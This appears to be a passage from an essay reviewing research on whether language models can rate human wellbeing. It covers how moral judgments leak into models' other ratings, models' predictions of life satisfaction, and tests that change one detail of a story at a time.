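- A dying man shows his granddaughter a poem he has written. She finds it dull but tells him she loves it. He is delighted for the few days he has left and never learns the truth.
- A man asks a colleague about the speech he gave at his daughter's wedding. The colleague truthfully answers that it was tedious. He can't give the speech again, and he is miserable for a week.

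The lie should get a positive wellbeing rating and the honest remark a negative one. A moral rating could rank the honest remark above the lie, and one based on Kant's ethics would.

Each story also needs a twin in which the speaker's words and the listener's feelings stay the same and only the honesty changes. In the twins, the granddaughter really does love the poem, and the colleague secretly enjoyed the speech. Suppose a model gives these ratings:

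| | Praise for the poem | Criticism of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on the listener | +4 | -5 |
| Rating if the speaker is honest | +6 | -3 |
| Rating if the speaker is lying | +2 | -7 |

The model's ratings do reflect the listener's feelings, since praise scores 9 points above criticism whether or not the speaker is honest. But honesty alone changes the ratings by 4 points. A machine using this model would choose an honest compliment that did someone 1 point of good (rated +3) over the kind lie that did 4 points of good.

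Some philosophers would say honesty should make a difference here, because they think deception makes a person's life go worse even if the person never finds out. A designer therefore has to choose an account of wellbeing before deciding the right answer to this test.

No published study seems to have given a model such pairs and asked for wellbeing ratings. The closest, *Value as Semantic Embedding*, was an early test of GPT-3.5 that tried to extract separate moral and selfish values from the model's internal representations of phrases. The two were badly mixed up, with "winning the lottery" scored as highly moral and "losing my wallet" as immoral. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), small, openly available models rated harm and wrongness separately, and the two ratings were linked. That link alone isn't evidence that the models confused harm with wrongness, because more harmful acts usually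 are more wrong.

### How far morality leaks into other ratings

*Value Entanglement* avoided this problem by pairing morality with unrelated qualities. Its 17 sentences describe actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and each has four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Two groups of 67 people rated the sentences, one for morality and the other for grammar. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05, so people judged the two qualities separately.

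When asked to rate a sentence's grammar, many models didn't ignore what the sentence described. On a scale from -10 to +10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of -3.77 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water, although that sentence contained a small error.

In a second test, the researchers added an object of known price to each sentence, such as a watch worn by a nurse at the kidney donation, and the models rated how valuable the object was. If a model distinguished the qualities, its correlations in the table's two columns about morality would be near 0.

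| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and grammar | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

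Qwen 2.5 7B's price ratings followed the morality of the action much more closely than the price of the object. But all six models' moral ratings correlated at 0.97 or more with people's and were almost unaffected by grammar or price. If wellbeing ratings behave like the price ratings, even a model whose moral ratings closely match people's could give wellbeing ratings that are distorted by the action's morality.

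GPT-5.4 Nano passed the grammar test and failed the price test, so a designer can't infer from either one that a model would keep morality out of its wellbeing ratings. The researchers didn't find the problem in the large closed models they tested, but overall, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the amount of leakage. The price test also has no human baseline, and people might undervalue a watch in a story about a crime too.

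The researchers then tried to remove the leak. They averaged a model's internal activity over 48 sentences about good deeds and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about bad ones. This gave them a direction in the activity that corresponds to morality. They reversed the part of the activity along this direction while the model rated prices. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on which layer they changed. Grammar ratings also improved, and two other models gave similar results.

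This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other ratings. But the intervention isn't ready to use on wellbeing ratings. It requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't give for closed models, and it might remove information about harm along with information about blame.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives a reason to worry that the ratings measure something other than wellbeing. The researchers studied 14 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. In each, they found ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that strongly affected the model's moral judgments. Disabling these heads weakened the models' preference for the better of two actions by a median of 23 percent when the actions differed morally, and by 28 percent when they differed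 in prudence, manners, taste or evidence.

The same heads also mattered when nobody had done anything right or wrong, as in winning or losing a raffle. So these models seem to use some of the same heads to judge what is right and what is good for a person. But when they had to complete a phrase by naming the kind of standard at stake, their answers matched human annotators' 81 to 92 percent of the time, which suggests they can still distinguish the two.

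Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged the risk to others more harshly, and in none did they judge it less harshly. That is reasonable for a moral judgment, but a wellbeing rating should depend only on how much the victim stands to lose. (The seatbelt pair isn't a perfect test of this, since a child has more years of life to lose.)

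Nobody knows exactly why models mix different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* suggests that the cause may be the word "good", which people use for deeds, meals and sentences alike. It found similar overlap in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that training can't be the whole cause. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that many scales of meaning, such as kind to cruel, reduce to about three dimensions in models' representations of words. Models could easily mix up qualities that share so few dimensions.

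### Predicting how satisfied people are

Even a model that keeps morality out of its ratings may have wrong ideas about what makes people's lives go well. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) tested this by comparing models' predictions with the answers of 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models read profiles of individual people, including their income, health, religion and trust in the police, and predicted each person's satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. (The first section drew on an earlier version of this study.)

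The researchers compared the models with ordinary regressions, which are formulas that give each fact in the profile a fixed weight. The regressions missed people's real answers by an average of 1.37 points. The average error was 1.57 points for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B, and somewhere from 1.57 to 1.80 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the answers of 80 percent of the respondents before testing them on the rest, while the language models had seen no answers. But a machine that rates a new action would usually have no answers to learn from either. All four language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

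Every method made its largest errors for people at the ends of the scale, especially those who rated their lives at 4 or below. Some of this is unavoidable, because a forecaster with limited information does best to guess near the average, which gives the largest errors for the unhappiest people. But the pattern was stronger for the language models than for the regressions, and the least satisfied people are the ones a utilitarian would most often want to help.

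The models also gave the wrong weight to many facts. They exaggerated the importance of education and democracy, and the damage done by unemployment and poor health. They underrated income and the feeling of being free to choose how to live. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same slope in both. If a system used the predicted slopes to decide where to send money, it would send too little to poor countries.

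The models' predictions showed little of the difference between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, the satisfaction people reported in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. They missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and most of the shortfall in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

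Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct one of these errors by telling Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction. Its predictions for four African countries improved, though some error remained. The added information also unintentionally changed its predictions for other regions.

### Judging by similar wording

The researchers suspected that the models relied on which words tend to occur together. To test this, they invented facts that no training text could contain. They gave the models fake research papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people who have a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. Then they added one such detail to each person's profile.

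Some of the details lay between the unicorn and dinosaur ones in meaning, and the fake papers didn't mention them. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* lists these intermediate details, which include hearing messages from mythical beings, befriending creatures that speak riddles and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. GPT, Gemma and Llama predicted gradually lower satisfaction as the details moved from unicorns to dinosaurs. When the fake papers reported the opposite, this trend reversed. Claude's predictions varied less across the details and didn't differ significantly from those it made without the papers.

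Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models treat similar wording as if it meant similar effects. Their experiment shows that three of the models generalize this way, but it's less clear that this was a mistake. Someone who learned that unicorn voices cheer people up might sensibly expect fairy whispers to do the same. The exaggerated importance of education is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the right answer is known from the survey.

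### A level is not an effect

The study tested how well models predict people's level of satisfaction, not the effect of an action on it, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose Marta's satisfaction would be 4 without a new clinic in her town and 5 with it. A model that predicts 7 and 8 is off by 3 points both times but gets the clinic's 1-point effect exactly right. Another model that predicts 4.5 both times is off by only half a point each time but predicts that the clinic has no effect.

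Comparing different people doesn't show the effect of an event either. If unemployed people average 5 and employed people 7, losing a job doesn't necessarily lower wellbeing by 2 points, since poor health may cause both unemployment and unhappiness. So the study's results are a reason to distrust models' ideas about wellbeing, especially for poor and unhappy people, but a designer can't use them to estimate how large the errors in a wellbeing rating would be. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest predicting changes over time as a natural next step.

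### Raters and the people affected

The life-satisfaction study compared models with people's reports about their own lives, but most of the comparisons in the previous section used raters' guesses about how an event affects somebody else. The pleasantness questions in ETHICS also rely on guesses. According to *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), their answers come from people judging what a typical person from the US would find more pleasant. A perfect score therefore shows that a model agrees with those people's guesses.

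Guesses about other people's feelings can be poor. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark each as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Six other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged the same posts. Their agreement with the users, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

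The models did better than the human raters overall. Averaged across emotions, they found 50 percent of the emotions that authors had marked, while raters of the same age group, gender and race as the author found 29 percent. When the models or these raters named an emotion, they were right 38 percent of the time. The models also generally agreed with each other more than the human raters did. Anyone without the authors' own answers would have taken that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

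A study that scores models by their agreement with human raters can give a model a low score for a correct answer. Suppose people who have never used a wheelchair rate losing the use of one's legs at -9, and people who have lived with it for years rate it at -4. If the study's raters all come from the first group, a model that answers -4 will score worse than one that answers -9, even though -4 matches the ratings of people who have experienced the loss.

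Self-reports can also mislead, because people may misremember, give the answer they think others want, or use the same scale differently from one another. They also can't observe how they would have felt without the action, so researchers need a comparison group to estimate it. If tenants' average satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 after a rent increase, and that of similar tenants whose rent stayed the same falls from 7 to 6.5, the increase probably lowered satisfaction by about 1.5 points. Average effects estimated this way would be a much better standard for wellbeing ratings than raters' guesses, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

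### If there is no true value

A sceptic can object that wellbeing ratings have no correct answer. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, getting what one wants or something else, and no experiment can show that -6 is the correct rating for a rent increase. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem for model judges in general in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings of an item into one "correct" rating, but if the question is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle, there may be no single correct rating.

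The lack of a natural unit is the easier problem to address, because researchers can still test whether a wellbeing rating changes when something important changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, but a thermometer whose reading falls as water gets warmer is still broken. The water-quality study ran this kind of test with prices, incomes and the size of a clean-up, without knowing what a clean river is worth.

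Suppose a model has rated how much Leo's late-night drumming harms his neighbor Ida, who can hear it through the wall. A researcher could change one detail at a time:

| Change to the story | What should happen to the rating |
|---|---|
| The drumming goes on for a year instead of one night | It should become much more negative |
| Ida is away and the flat is empty | It should rise to about 0 |
| Leo drums out of spite, but Ida doesn't know that | It should stay the same |
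| Leo's name is Martin | It should stay the same |

A model has to respond to relevant changes as well as ignore irrelevant ones, because a model that ignored every change would still pass the last two tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured these abilities separately for seven model judges in four subject areas. People decided which way each relevant edit should move the verdict. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits scored 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

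These tests require agreement about which details affect wellbeing, though not a complete theory of it. Almost everyone would accept that losing sleep for a year is worse than losing it for a night. The third change is more controversial, since someone might think that being the target of spite is bad for Ida even if she never knows.

Like rankings, the tests don't show how large the differences between ratings should be. A model could rate a year of drumming as twice as bad as one night or 200 times as bad, and its ratings would move in the right direction either way. Researchers can narrow the range by asking how many people would have to lose one night's sleep for it to be as bad as one person losing a year's, then checking the ratings against the answer. But people have to supply that answer, and they may disagree.
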